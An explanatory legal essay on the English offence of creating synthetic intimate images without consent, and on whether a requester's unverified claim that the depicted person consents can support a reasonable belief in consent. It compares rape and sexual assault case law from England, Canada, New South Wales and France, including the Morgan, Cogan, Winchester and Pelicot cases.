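# Reasonable belief in consent, and whether a requester's word can support it in AI image generation

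## Where does belief in consent enter an intimate-image offence?

An intimate-image offence is a crime of taking, making or sharing a nude or sexual picture of someone without that person's consent. A trial may have to decide both whether the person consented and what the defendant believed about it. The defendant's belief matters because people make mistakes about consent, and lawmakers have to decide which mistakes to excuse. For most of these offences in England and Wales, a mistake excuses the defendant only if it was reasonable. Since 6 February 2026, the same rule has applied to making synthetic images, including AI-generated ones.

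Three parties matter when someone uses an AI system to make such a picture. The *requester* is the user who asks for the image. The *depicted person* is the real, identifiable adult whom the image appears to show. The *operator* is the company or person that runs the AI system and offers it to users. The depicted person usually takes no part in the exchange, so anything the operator learns about consent comes from the requester.

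A user might upload a photograph of a clothed adult woman, write "she's my girlfriend and she's fine with it", and ask for a nude version. The message is an *unverified assertion*, meaning a statement that the depicted person agreed, with nothing to check it against. It may be true, but the words would be the same whether the woman suggested the picture herself, made a vague remark months ago that the user is now stretching, knows nothing about it, or is not the user's girlfriend at all.

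### The elements of section 66E

The English creation offence is section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Parliament added it in 2025 through a provision headed *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, which forms section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Ministers brought it into force with *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The prosecution has to prove three things about the defendant (A) and the depicted person (B):

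- A intentionally created a purported intimate image of B.
- B did not consent to its creation.
- A did not reasonably believe that B consented.

A *purported intimate image* is one that looks like a photograph or film of the person, appears to be of an adult, and appears to show that person in an intimate state. A pencil drawing doesn't count because nobody would take it for a photograph. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the justice minister who took the clause through the House of Lords, said in debates reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* page that an intimate state covers sexual acts and the most intimate parts of the body, whether exposed or covered with underwear. Pasting an emoji over them makes no difference. Under section 66E, turning a clothed picture into a nude one is plainly "creating" a purported intimate image, but an edit that adds nothing intimate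 to an existing photograph, such as brightening a nude picture, is not.

The Act does not define "creates", a point that Danielle Reece-Greenhalgh, a criminal defence solicitor, raised in *Deepfakes and the criminal law* while the Bill was still before Parliament. Reece-Greenhalgh observed that the nearest existing concept is the "making" of indecent images of children, which the courts have stretched to cover downloading and photocopying, but assumed that "creating" would be narrower and mean bringing the image into being. Even on the narrower meaning, it is arguable who the creator is when one person types a request and another's machine produces the picture, although section 66F makes the request an offence in its own right.

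The third element, belief in consent, becomes relevant only once the prosecution has proved the second, that B did not consent. If the woman in the example did agree, nobody has committed the section 66E offence, even if the requester doubted that she had. If she did not agree, the requester is guilty if they had no belief in her consent or believed in it on poor grounds. A requester who reasonably believed she consented is not guilty, even though the image was made without her agreement. The depicted person therefore bears the consequences of a reasonable mistake, at least as far as this offence goes.

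### Consent, and reasonable belief in it

The general definition of consent in the 2003 Act applies here, so a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Section 66G adds that consent to the creation of an image may be specific or general. A woman gives specific consent if she tells her partner he may make one particular picture of her, and general consent if she tells him he may make whatever pictures of her he likes. General consent counts as long as it covers the picture in question.

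She has to agree to the creation of the synthetic image. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a report by the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, took the same approach to real photographs, treating consent to a particular act of taking or sharing as consent to only that act. By the same reasoning, a woman does not agree to a synthetic nude by posing for the clothed photograph it is made from, or by having once sent her partner a real nude. A requester who says she is "fine with it" has not said which of these things she is supposedly fine with.

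For a *reasonable belief in consent*, the defendant must actually have believed that the woman consented, and that belief must have been reasonable. Someone who never thought about her wishes had no such belief. In deciding whether a belief was reasonable under section 66G, the court must consider all the circumstances, "including any steps A has taken to ascertain whether B consents". Such steps are relevant but not required, so a court could acquit a defendant who didn't ask on the day because the couple had made such pictures together for years, and it could convict one who made only a token enquiry.

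The provision is also in the present tense, so the belief has to be that B *consents*. A requester who thinks that his girlfriend would laugh and say yes if she knew about the picture is predicting her response, which on the ordinary meaning of the words is different from believing that she consents. SWGfL's *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images ('Deepfakes')*, a guide for people harmed by such images, says that "I thought they'd be okay with it" is not enough without some good reason to think that the person agreed.

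The 2003 Act supplies presumptions about consent for some sexual offences. Under section 76, a defendant who deliberately deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act cannot argue that she consented or that he believed she did. Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends section 76 to the sharing of intimate images, and sections 75 and 76 to a new offence of taking them, though these changes did not take effect when the Act was passed. The schedule adds no presumption to section 66E. Once the changes are in force, a man who gets his girlfriend to agree by lying about what the picture is for would face a conclusive presumption if he shared it. If he were charged under section 66E with creating it, the court would have to decide whether she consented and what he reasonably believed.

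### Who has to prove what

The lack of a reasonable belief in consent is part of the offence, so the defendant does not have to prove such a belief. The prosecution has to make the court sure that the defendant either did not hold the belief or held it unreasonably. Only magistrates' courts try the offence, so magistrates decide this, not a jury. They must acquit if they think the defendant may have believed that the woman consented and may have had reasonable grounds.

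Section 66E also contains a similar-sounding defence of *reasonable excuse*, but the defendant has to prove this one. The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025) explain that the standard is the balance of probabilities, so the defendant must show that the excuse more likely than not existed and was reasonable. According to the notes, the defence is expected to succeed only in very rare cases and is extremely unlikely to succeed where the image appears to show sexual activity.

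The two arguments also rest on different facts. The Law Commission, writing about real photographs, gave the examples of a doctor who needs a picture of a breast injury to treat an unconscious patient, and a court that needs an image of a sexual assault as evidence when nobody can reach the victim to ask. The person who takes or shares such an image knows that there is no consent and has some other justification. A requester who writes "she's fine with it" is claiming that consent exists, so their argument is about belief.

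A defendant who loses on reasonable belief might then present the same story as a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define a reasonable excuse, so its wording does not rule this out, but the argument should ordinarily fail. If "I was told she agreed" could excuse a person whom the court has just found unreasonable for believing it, the third element of the offence would have little effect. The Secretary of State must review how the defence is working and publish the results within two years of commencement, by early February 2028.

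The maximum sentence is six months' imprisonment, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term rises to 51 weeks for offences committed after a provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, not yet in force, takes effect. Prosecutors must bring a charge within six months of having sufficient evidence and within three years of the act.

### From sharing to creating

English law was late to address the creation of intimate images. The "revenge porn" offence of 2015 punished people who disclosed a private sexual photograph in order to distress the person in it. According to *Communications Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, the offence did not cover a picture that had become sexual only through alteration. Someone who circulated a nude version of a clothed photograph had therefore not committed it, even if they meant to cause distress.

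In 2022 the Law Commission recommended a broader base offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. It wanted the sharing offence to cover altered and wholly synthetic pictures. Parliament enacted the sharing part as section 66B of the 2003 Act, which covers sharing or threatening to share an intimate photograph or film and has applied since 31 January 2024. Parliament later repeated the section's rules on general and specific consent, and on how to judge a belief in consent, for the creation offence.

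The Law Commission did not want a making offence because it concluded that most of the harm came when somebody shared the image or threatened to. It took this view even though consultees had told it that making such images might be common and could do similar harm to other forms of intimate-image abuse, and it knew of a single "nudifying" website that had drawn 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. Reece-Greenhalgh quotes a passage from the full report that gives a second reason, that the police would find a making offence difficult to enforce. Enforcement is still a concern, because a person can make an image and never send it to anyone. Reece-Greenhalgh expected most cases to surface only when police searched a device for some other reason or a third party came across the picture.

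Campaigners replied that the existence of such an image is itself a violation, and Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge argued this in the House of Lords. The government's first draft, set out in the debates on Parallel Parliament, would have punished creation only if the motive was to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification. The minister moved that draft but withdrew it, and promised an offence based on consent alone. The version he brought back at Third Reading in February 2025 had no motive requirement, and it became section 66E. Parliament has since targeted the tools as well, with an offence of making or supplying *Purported intimate image generators*.

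Dropping the motive requirement made belief in consent far more important. Under the first draft, a defendant who wanted neither to humiliate nor to gratify anyone would not have been guilty. Under section 66E, that person needs actual consent, a reasonable belief in it, or one of the rare excuses. Reece-Greenhalgh thought this an ethical weakness because the offence covers people who experiment in private and mean no harm, many of them probably adolescent boys. Lord Ponsonby answered that a consent-based offence protects victims better and sends a clearer message. The Law Commission had already opposed motive tests for taking and sharing intimate images, arguing that the conduct harms the victim whatever the motive and that a particular motive can be hard to prove.

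### Other fault elements

The *fault element* of an offence is the state of mind, or failure of care, that the prosecution must prove in addition to the act. Lawmakers have set it at several levels for consent. The hardest to prove is *knowledge* that the depicted person did not consent. *Recklessness* covers a defendant who was aware of a risk that the person did not consent and went ahead anyway, though the exact test varies by country. A test of unreasonable belief, as in section 66E, also covers someone who never noticed the risk but should have. Some offences require no fault about consent. Under section 66B(2) in England, for example, a person who shares an intimate image in order to humiliate the person in it is guilty if that person did not consent, whatever the sharer believed about consent. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a comparative survey for the Northern Ireland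 Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that creation offences are increasingly based on consent rather than motive.

### Why images of children are a separate matter

Section 66E applies only to an image that appears to be of an adult. The test is the predominant impression the image conveys, so a picture can qualify even if some physical features shown are those of a person under 18. Sexual images of children come under older offences. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and possessing one is a crime under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The Law Commission excluded that body of law from its review, according to the terms of reference on its project page, *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*. As a rule, a child's agreement does not make such an image lawful, so a requester's reasonable belief that the child had agreed would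 not be a defence.

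## How do courts decide whether a belief in consent was reasonable?

The belief test in section 66G uses the same words as the test for rape in section 1 of the 2003 Act, which courts have applied for more than twenty years. Section 66E is new, and the magistrates who try it seldom publish their reasons, so appeal decisions on rape and sexual assault are the natural source of guidance. The comparison is limited because rape cases are usually about how the defendant interpreted the words and behaviour of the complainant (the alleged victim) while they were together, whereas someone who makes a synthetic image may never have met the person depicted.

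### Two questions about one belief

Rape trials use the same two-stage test as section 66E. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Jacobs* (2023) that the jury asks whether the defendant believed the complainant consented and, if so, whether that belief was reasonable. Parliament added the second stage in 2003. Under the earlier law, set by *DPP v Morgan*, an honest belief in consent was a complete defence to rape, however unreasonable it was.

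In some other areas of criminal law, an honest belief still counts even if it was unreasonable. The case summary *B v Regina* (2013) quotes Lord Justice Hughes on two examples. In self-defence, courts generally judge a defendant on the facts as he genuinely believed them to be. In criminal damage, a person commits no offence if he honestly believes that the owner consented or would have consented. A man who scribbles on his girlfriend's photograph can therefore rely on an honest guess that she wouldn't have minded, but that guess is no defence under section 66E if he makes a purported intimate image of her without her consent.

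English law gives juries and magistrates little guidance on what "reasonable" means. During the *Jacobs* trial, the jury asked the judge for a legal definition. He answered that there wasn't one, because it was for them to set the standard in light of all the circumstances. Magistrates trying a section 66E case will also have to set the standard themselves, so two benches could reach different results on similar facts.

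A defendant can also believe in consent that the complainant did not give, as arguably happened in the Court of Appeal's *R v Adil Malik* (2025). Late one night in 2020, Malik followed an 18-year-old stranger along an unlit riverside path and had oral and vaginal sex with her. She testified that she had gone along with it out of fear and had taken care not to provoke him. His barrister accepted that there was evidence she had not consented, but argued that Malik could not have known this from anything visible to him, and that the judge should have stopped the trial.

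The court agreed that the two issues are separate and called the barrister's points good and strong, but held that they were for the jury to weigh. It then listed what Malik knew. The woman had told him she was drunk and upset, and she had walked quickly away from him for about 15 minutes. When he said he wanted sex, she replied that she wasn't there for that, and she later told him she wanted to go home. He had told her about smashing up his kitchen and had mentioned a gun. The court held that a jury could conclude from these facts that he did not reasonably believe that she consented, and it dismissed his appeal. Her private fear proved that she did not consent, but the case on his belief depended on what he himself had seen, heard and said.

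### Which circumstances count

The phrase "all the circumstances" could be read to include everything about the defendant, even a mental illness that made a false belief feel certain. The defendant in *R v B*, decided in January 2013, had paranoid schizophrenia and a number of delusional beliefs when he raped his partner. The trial judge told the jury to ignore his illness when deciding whether any belief in her consent was reasonable. On appeal, his barrister argued that the jury should have asked what was reasonable for a man in his circumstances, including his illness.

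According to the law report reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *B v R* (2013), the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal because a psychiatrist had testified that the defendant's illness did not affect his ability to understand whether his partner was saying no, and he had never claimed to have misunderstood her. That was enough to decide the case, but the court added that even if his delusions had made him think she consented, they could not have made the belief reasonable, because a delusional belief is irrational by definition. It might not be his fault that he was ill, but the test under the Act is whether the belief was reasonable, not whether he was to blame for holding it.

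The court accepted that a defendant's personality or abilities might sometimes be relevant. It suggested that a person of low intelligence, or one with a proven inability to recognise behavioural cues, might hold a belief that was not irrational, even though most people would not have held it. Whether such a belief was reasonable would depend on the facts.

Robin Jacobs tried to use that opening. He was a lawyer who had met a woman on Tinder and had consensual sex with her on two occasions. On the second, he moved on to anal sex without asking. They had never discussed it, and she told him to stop. He said that she had consented at first or, if she hadn't, that he had reasonably believed she did because the act was a natural progression. The judge warned the jury not to assume that her willingness to have vaginal sex gave him reasonable grounds for believing that she agreed to something else.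 The jury convicted him of rape. His new lawyers then argued that the jurors should have considered whether his autism had caused him to miss non-verbal cues.

The Court of Appeal accepted that autism may be relevant where the reasonableness of a belief depends on reading subtle social signals, but it refused the defendant permission to appeal. Two psychiatrists had described the link between his autism and the incident as theoretical. Neither had identified a cue that he missed, and he said he had judged earlier partners' wishes without difficulty. The court said the standard remained objective, although the circumstances to which it applies can sometimes include a defendant's particular characteristics.

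On this reasoning, if a delusion convinces a requester that a singer is sending him secret messages and wants him to make nude pictures of her, his belief in her consent is not reasonable. A requester with autism who took a sarcastic "oh, go on then" literally might have a better argument, if he could produce the message and evidence of how he understands such remarks. If the depicted person never communicated with him, there was no social signal for him to misread.

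### How much checking the law demands

The prosecution in *Malik* also relied on the defendant's failure to find out whether the woman was willing. The Court of Appeal agreed that he had no duty to ask outright, but held that doing nothing to find out can count against a defendant. It warned that the *Crown Court Compendium*, a guide judges use when directing juries, should not be read to mean that a failure to enquire is irrelevant.

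Suppose a man downloads a colleague's holiday photograph and makes a nude version, telling himself that a woman who posts swimwear pictures wouldn't object. Nothing in their dealings gave him reason to infer her consent, so his failure to ask ought to weigh heavily against him, though an English court would still treat it as one circumstance among others.

New South Wales has a stricter rule for sexual assault. Under section 61HK of its Crimes Act 1900, a belief in consent is not reasonable if the accused said or did nothing, within a reasonable time before the sexual activity or during it, to find out whether the other person consented. The rule exempts some accused people with a cognitive or mental health impairment. Asking a question satisfies this rule, but the court must still decide whether the resulting belief was reasonable.

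Under section 273.2 of Canada's Criminal Code, a person charged with sexual assault cannot rely on a mistaken belief in consent unless they took *reasonable steps*, in the circumstances known to them at the time, to ascertain that the complainant was consenting. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R v Barton* (*Canada Supreme Court Reports*, 2019). Cindy Gladue, an Indigenous woman and sex worker, bled to death in Bradley Barton's hotel room from a wound that he admitted causing during sexual activity. He said that she had consented or that he had honestly believed she did, partly because they had done something similar the night before for the same price. A jury acquitted him of murder and manslaughter.

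The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial for Barton on manslaughter. The trial judge had mentioned reasonable steps to the jury without explaining that the defence was unavailable unless Barton had taken them. He had also failed to warn jurors about mistakes of law that Barton's lawyers had presented as mistakes of fact. To rely on the defence in Canada, the accused must have believed that the complainant *communicated* consent, by words or conduct, to the particular sexual act at the time it took place. The absence of any sign of disagreement does not count as communication, and neither does similar activity on an earlier night or the accused's speculation about what she was thinking. A belief that she had agreed in advance to whatever he wanted to do is also no defence.

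Not all of the Canadian approach carries over to English image law. Section 66G expressly recognises general consent, so a requester who believes that his partner has agreed to any pictures he wants to make is not making the Canadian kind of legal mistake. His difficulty would be showing why he believed it. The Canadian treatment of silence and speculation is easier to apply, because a requester who has heard nothing from the depicted person has only his own assumptions to rely on.

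Canadian judges also keep the defence from the jury unless it has an "air of reality", which requires some evidence both that the accused took reasonable steps and that he honestly held the belief. If there is such evidence, the prosecution must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal Notebook, an online guide to Canadian criminal law, quotes a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *R v Osolin*, for the rule that a bare assertion of belief does not raise the defence without some support from other evidence or circumstances.

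England has a similar rule for some offences. In *R v Ciccarelli*, a man charged with sexually touching a sleeping woman said he had believed she consented. *Evidence of consent* (2011), a note by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, explains the Court of Appeal's ruling that his word could not raise the issue without some evidence that the belief was reasonable. The rule comes from section 75 of the 2003 Act, which presumes, in situations such as sleep, that the complainant did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they did. Section 75 does not apply to section 66E, so magistrates must consider a requester's claimed belief even if he offers nothing to support it, though they are free to reject it.

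The effect of failing to take reasonable steps is disputed in Canada. In *R v Morrison* (2019), a case about luring children online, the Supreme Court held that an accused who took no reasonable steps to check the other person's age loses the defence of mistaken belief, but that the prosecution must still prove his guilty state of mind. According to its docket, the court heard an appeal in *Bevin Kerry Degale v. His Majesty the King* (2026) in May 2026 and reserved its decision. One issue is whether the prosecution must prove anything more in a sexual assault case after the court has rejected the defence. The Vancouver Rape Relief Society, an intervener represented by the law professors Isabel Grant and Janine Benedet, argued that extending *Morrison* in this way would nullify the reasonable-steps rule. Writing separately in *Sexual Assault, Fault and the Charter*, Grant and Benedet (2026)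 urge the court to treat the rule as changing the fault element itself, and complain that judges have been reluctant to expect men to stop until they have the information they need.

The Canadian and New South Wales rules described here apply to sexual assault, not image offences, but they show that lawmakers can require some form of enquiry. The British Parliament could have done so in section 66G but chose the more flexible English wording.

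### Beliefs formed through a screen

Cases about age are closer to the situation of a requester who knows someone only through pictures. In *Rex v BNE* (2023), reported by the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, a man had exchanged sexual messages on social media with an undercover police officer. The officer's profile gave an age of 18, but the officer later claimed to be 14. The defendant said he had believed throughout that he was talking to an adult playing a role. He relied on the profile picture and other images he had received, which he thought showed a woman aged 19 to 23. The trial judge refused to tell the defence how old the person in the pictures was, and the jury convicted the defendant of two attempted child sex offences.

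The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the trial had been unfair, without deciding that his belief was reasonable. If the pictures were unaltered photographs of a real person aged 16 or over, the jury should have known her true age, because an accurate picture of an adult could help explain why he thought he was dealing with one. If the police had digitally created the pictures or altered them to look younger, the age of the person originally photographed was irrelevant, and the jury should have focused on the images he saw.

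A court using the same approach under section 66E would look at the profile, messages and pictures the requester had in front of him when he made the image. A private message from the depicted person that he had no way of seeing would not count against him, and he could not justify his belief with something he discovered afterwards. The comparison with age is limited, because an ordinary photograph shows roughly how old someone looks but not whether she would agree to a nude version of it.

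Website rules are weak evidence for a similar reason. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Morrison* (2019), a police officer had posed online as a 14-year-old girl. According to the Equality Project's *Selected Case Law*, the accused said he thought he was role-playing with an adult woman, partly because the site required users of that section to be over 18. Such a rule does not show whether anybody obeyed it. The Canadian law at issue barred him from relying on his belief about the other person's age unless he had taken reasonable steps to find it out, and the court held that a step is not reasonable if it does not reasonably support the belief.

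### What happens when the dispute is about images

Two trials over real footage show how a dispute about consent to an image can arise, although neither was brought under section 66B or 66E. In *R v BVA* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, police found a video on a man's phone that showed him touching the breasts of a woman who appeared to be asleep. He said she was awake and acting out a fantasy, that filming was a big feature of their sex life, and that she had agreed to it. She said she might have agreed to the touching, but never to being filmed. They had once broken up badly, she did not fully trust him, and she especially objected to any recording that showed her face.

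The charge was sexual assault, so the issue was whether the defendant reasonably believed that she consented to the touching. The prosecution argued that filming her without her knowledge had undermined any consent she gave to being touched. The judge told jurors that they could convict only if they were sure that she had not consented to the filming, that being filmed was part of the sexual touching, and that the defendant had no reasonable belief in her consent to the touching. The jury convicted, so it must have rejected his claim that she had agreed to the video. The Court of Appeal found ample evidence to support that rejection in what she had said about her own wishes.

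The older disclosure offence, which covered the "revenge porn" cases, did not include reasonable belief in the depicted person's consent among its statutory defences. Clegg (2023), in *Stephen Bear 21-Month Custodial Sentence Sends a Message*, describes the trial of Bear, a television personality who had uploaded footage of himself having sex with his partner to OnlyFans, a subscription site. A jury convicted him of voyeurism and of disclosing private sexual films. Clegg notes that prosecutors in disclosure cases seldom had difficulty proving a lack of consent, and that the harder question was whether the defendant had intended to cause distress. Bear's conviction for disclosure therefore does not show how a court would treat a belief in consent under section 66B or 66E.

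### When the defendant obtained consent by deception

The two-stage test does not apply in cases covered by section 76 of the 2003 Act, where the defendant deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act or induced her to consent by impersonating someone she knows personally. Once the prosecution proves the deception or impersonation, no evidence can rebut the presumptions against the defendant. Judges interpret the section narrowly.

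Two cases of online deception show how hard it can be to separate deception about the purpose of an act from deception about identity or consequences. In *R v Devonald*, which the Court of Appeal summarised in *BVA*, a 37-year-old man posed as the complainant's online girlfriend and persuaded him to perform a sexual act on camera. The court held that a jury could find that the man had deceived the complainant about the purpose of the act. In *R v B*, a separate case decided in April 2013, a man used false identities to make his girlfriend perform sexual acts over a web link. LCCSA's *R v B (2013)* (2013) records that the trial judge was wrong to put section 76 to the jury without analysing the word "purpose" or explaining that deception about identity and consequences was not enough.

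Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will extend section 76 to taking and sharing intimate images, and also to secretly keeping a copy of a picture sent for limited-time viewing and to recording a person breast-feeding. The Act became law in April 2026, but its first regulations brought only some provisions into force on 29 June, and the official text still showed Schedule 13 as prospective in July. The schedule leaves out both section 66E and the offence of requesting an image under section 66F. The omission may make little practical difference, since many people who make synthetic images never approach the depicted person and so have no occasion to deceive her.

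Where a requester obtained her agreement by lying, the court will have to fall back on the general definition of consent in section 74. Under *BVA*, a deception or failure to disclose something negates consent to sexual touching only if it is closely connected to the sexual activity itself and not merely to the surrounding circumstances. It is not enough that the complainant would have refused if she had known the truth. Courts have held that a man's lie about having had a vasectomy does not meet this standard, but that a woman's pretence of being a boy can. The secret filming in *BVA* met it because the recording was integral to the touching.

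Courts have not settled how the same reasoning would apply to making an image. If a man told his girlfriend that he wanted to make a swimsuit picture and then made a nude one, the lie would concern the image itself, and her agreement would not cover it. If he promised to keep a nude picture private while planning to post it, a court might treat the lie as one about a later consequence, as with the vasectomy. It might equally hold that a picture made for publication has a different purpose from one made for the couple, so she never agreed to its creation. If a requester's lie negated her consent and he knew he had misled her, he would struggle to show that he reasonably believed she consented.

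Section 76 applies only to deception of the person whose consent is in question. If a requester lies to the operator of an image generator about the depicted person's agreement, the section creates no presumption about what the operator believed.

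## Has another person's word ever excused a mistaken belief in consent?

It has at least once, in England in 1975. The Court of Appeal quashed a man's rape conviction because he believed, after listening to the woman's husband, that she consented, even though the jury had found that he had no reasonable grounds for believing it. Parliament has since abolished the rule that an unreasonable belief in consent could be a defence, and more recent defendants who relied on a husband's word have lost, in England and in France.

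All of these men faced charges of rape or sexual assault. Their cases are still the nearest precedents for someone who makes an intimate image because another person says that the depicted person is happy with it. People can convey somebody else's supposed consent in different ways, and each leads the listener into a different mistake:

- *Reported consent* is a statement about what the subject said or wants, such as "I asked my wife and she's up for it". If the statement is false, the listener is wrong about a fact.
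- *Delegated consent* is permission that one person gives on behalf of another, such as "she's my wife and I say you can". The listener may know perfectly well that she has said nothing. His mistake is to think that her husband's permission counts.
- *Impersonated consent* is a message that someone forges in the subject's name. The listener thinks he is hearing from her directly.

A requester who writes "she's my girlfriend and she's fine with it" is reporting consent.

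### A husband's word under the old law

The first of the English cases is *DPP v Morgan*, the source of the old honest-belief rule. The decision caused such public concern that the Home Secretary appointed the Advisory Group on the Law of Rape (1975) to review it, and the group's report sets out the facts. On an August evening in 1973, William Morgan was out with three younger men who served with him in the Royal Air Force. They had never met his wife, and he invited them home to have sex with her. The three later said he had told them that she might struggle a bit because it excited her, but that she would welcome them. Morgan denied saying this.

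Mrs Morgan was asleep in a room with her 11-year-old son when they arrived. Her husband pulled her out of bed, and she screamed to her sons to call the police. The men held her down by her arms and legs while each of the three raped her. Afterwards she drove straight to a hospital and reported it.

At trial, the three men said she had taken part enthusiastically. They also argued that even if she had not consented, they had genuinely believed she had. The judge told the jury that such a belief would excuse them only if they had reasonable grounds for it, and the jury convicted them.

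The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled by three to two that the judge had made a mistake about the law. Rape at that time required an intention to have sex with a woman without her consent, or recklessness about whether she consented. A man who genuinely believes that a woman consents has neither state of mind. The majority therefore concluded that an honest belief defeated the charge, whatever the man based it on. Weak grounds still mattered as evidence, because the more far-fetched a man's reasons were, the less likely a jury would be to accept that he had held the belief.

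The Lords nevertheless upheld every conviction, so *Morgan* changed the law without excusing any of the men who had appealed. ICLR's *R v Morgan (William Anthony)* notes that they applied the "proviso" in the Criminal Appeal Act 1968, which let a court dismiss an appeal despite a legal error if no miscarriage of justice had occurred. The jury had heard two irreconcilable accounts, one of a violent rape and one of an orgy that Mrs Morgan enjoyed. By convicting, the jurors showed they accepted Mrs Morgan's account of rape, and nobody who accepted it could have thought the men believed she was willing.

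It did excuse a man called Cogan, whose appeal came before the Court of Appeal within weeks. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, a case brief for law students, Cogan had been out drinking with Leak. When they got back to Leak's home, Leak told his wife that she was to have sex with Cogan. She sobbed throughout. Cogan said he had thought she consented because of what her husband had told him. The jury found that he did believe this but had no reasonable grounds, which made him guilty under the law as the trial judge had explained it.

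After *Morgan*, that finding gave Cogan a defence. The Court of Appeal held that his belief was "real if unreasonable", in the words of the case digest *Regina v Cogan and Another*, and quashed his conviction. It upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting rape.

### How the two cases would come out today

Cogan would be convicted under the 2003 Act. The jury in his case answered both questions in the modern two-stage test, finding that he believed the woman consented but had no reasonable grounds for that belief. His conviction was quashed in 1975 only because the law did not then require the belief to be reasonable.

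Morgan's companions would also lose, probably at an earlier stage. The presumptions in section 75 also apply where the defendant knew that someone was using violence against the complainant, so the three men would have had to point to some evidence that their belief was reasonable. Their only evidence was Morgan's alleged remark about his wife. If a judge thought that enough to put the issue to the jury, jurors would have had to weigh the remark against her screams for the police.

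The content of the alleged remark also made it a poor basis for belief. A man who accepts that a woman will struggle when she is willing cannot tell when she isn't, because he will interpret every protest as part of the game. Someone requesting a picture of a woman can similarly rule out the obvious check by saying "don't message her, it's an anniversary surprise". But that instruction also gives the listener a reason to doubt that she consented, because she cannot have agreed to a picture meant to surprise her unless she has given general consent to such pictures.

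### The Winchester trial

In November 2026 an English jury considered the same argument under the current law. Philip Young, a former Conservative councillor in Swindon, had drugged and raped his wife, Joanne, over 13 years and invited men he met online to abuse her at their home. CPS's *Man admits raping and drugging wife over 13-year period* (2026) lists the 48 offences against her to which he pleaded guilty, including 11 of rape and 11 of drugging her. One of the men he invited also pleaded guilty. Four others stood trial at Winchester Crown Court, and all said they had believed she was consenting.

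Irish Legal News' *England* reports that the evidence against two of them included Young's own recordings. Connor Sanderson-Doyle had answered an online advertisement, and the recording of his visit in June 2016 captured Joanne Young saying "No". Footage of Richard Wilkins, who came a month later, showed her blindfolded, restrained and apparently asleep. One defendant told the jury that he had thought a snoring woman was role-playing, according to Gulf News' *Man claims he mistook snoring for consent in UK rape trial*.

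According to ABC News' *4 men found guilty of crimes against British woman* (2026), the jury convicted all four: Norman Macksoni of rape, Wilkins of rape and assault by penetration, Sanderson-Doyle of assault by penetration and sexual touching, and Mohammed Hassan of sexual touching. The judge is due to sentence them, along with Young, on 21 and 22 December 2026.

Prosecutors had argued that the men could not rely on the husband's assurances and had to establish consent with Joanne Young herself. The verdicts do not confirm that rule, because jurors give no reasons. Some may have decided that the men never believed the husband, and others that they believed him but were unreasonable to do so. A jury's verdict also does not bind other courts. The 2003 Act does not require a reasonable belief to come from something the complainant said or did, so an English court still has to consider a third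 person's word as one of the circumstances, even if it gives that word very little weight.

The Young family objects to this. IBTimes UK's *Joanne Young Wife Rape Case Sparks Calls for Consent Law Changes* (2026) reports that Joanne Young has asked the government to review the law. In *Daughter of woman raped by husband and strangers calls for consent law*, Mitchell (2026) quotes Young's daughter's complaint that "someone's partner can consent for them" and that defendants can use this as an argument in court. The quoted words overstate the position, because a husband's permission has no legal effect on whether his wife consented. But she is right that defendants can raise it in court, since a defendant may tell the jury that he believed the husband, and the jury has to assess that claim.

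Under Canada's Criminal Code, there is no consent to sexual activity if someone other than the complainant expressed the agreement, and an accused person cannot rely on a belief that arose from such a statement. Under section 13 of the Sexual Offences (Scotland) Act 2009, there is no free agreement if the only indication of it came from another person. *Setting the Boundaries* (2000), the Home Office review that led to the 2003 Act, proposed a similar provision for England, but Parliament left it out.

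A provision of this kind deals easily with delegated consent. Reported consent is harder, because a defendant can say that the woman expressed her agreement to her husband and he merely passed it on. Canada deals with this for sexual assault by requiring agreement at the time of the act, but that requirement would not fit section 66E, which accepts general consent given in advance.

### The Pelicot defendants and French law on intent

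A court in Avignon heard much the same account two years before the Winchester verdicts. Dominique Pelicot had drugged his wife, Gisèle, and invited strangers he met online to rape her while she was unconscious. Many of the men tried with him said he had misled them into thinking that the couple had planned a sex game and that she was only pretending to be asleep, according to JURIST's *France court convicts 51 men in Dominique Pelicot mass rape trial* (2024). The court convicted all 51 defendants, including Pelicot, in December 2024.

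Other defendants argued that the husband's consent covered his wife too, according to ABC News' *Verdicts are due in the historic French rape trial*, an Associated Press report published just before the judgment. The press described these groups only as "many" and "some", so the exact number of men who relied on Pelicot's word is unclear. None of them avoided conviction by doing so.

The men had a legal reason to say they had been duped. French law at the time defined rape as sexual penetration by violence, constraint, threat or surprise, and did not mention consent. As with other serious crimes, the prosecution also had to prove intent. A man who honestly thought a woman was playing along did not intend to take her by surprise, however careless he had been. Here French law was closer to the rule in *Morgan* than to the 2003 Act, because the reasonableness of a belief mattered only as evidence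 of whether the man really held it. Laure Chabaud, one of the prosecutors, asked the judges to make clear in their verdict that accidental or involuntary rape does not exist.

The convictions are stronger evidence against the defence of relying on the husband's word than they would have been in England, because an English jury can convict a man who was sincerely but unreasonably mistaken. The Avignon judges had to find that the defendants meant to do what they did, and so had to reject their claims of an honest mistake. Pelicot's recordings made those claims easier to reject. Prospect's *Gisèle Pelicot's pedagogy of justice* describes hours of footage showing his wife unconscious and snoring.

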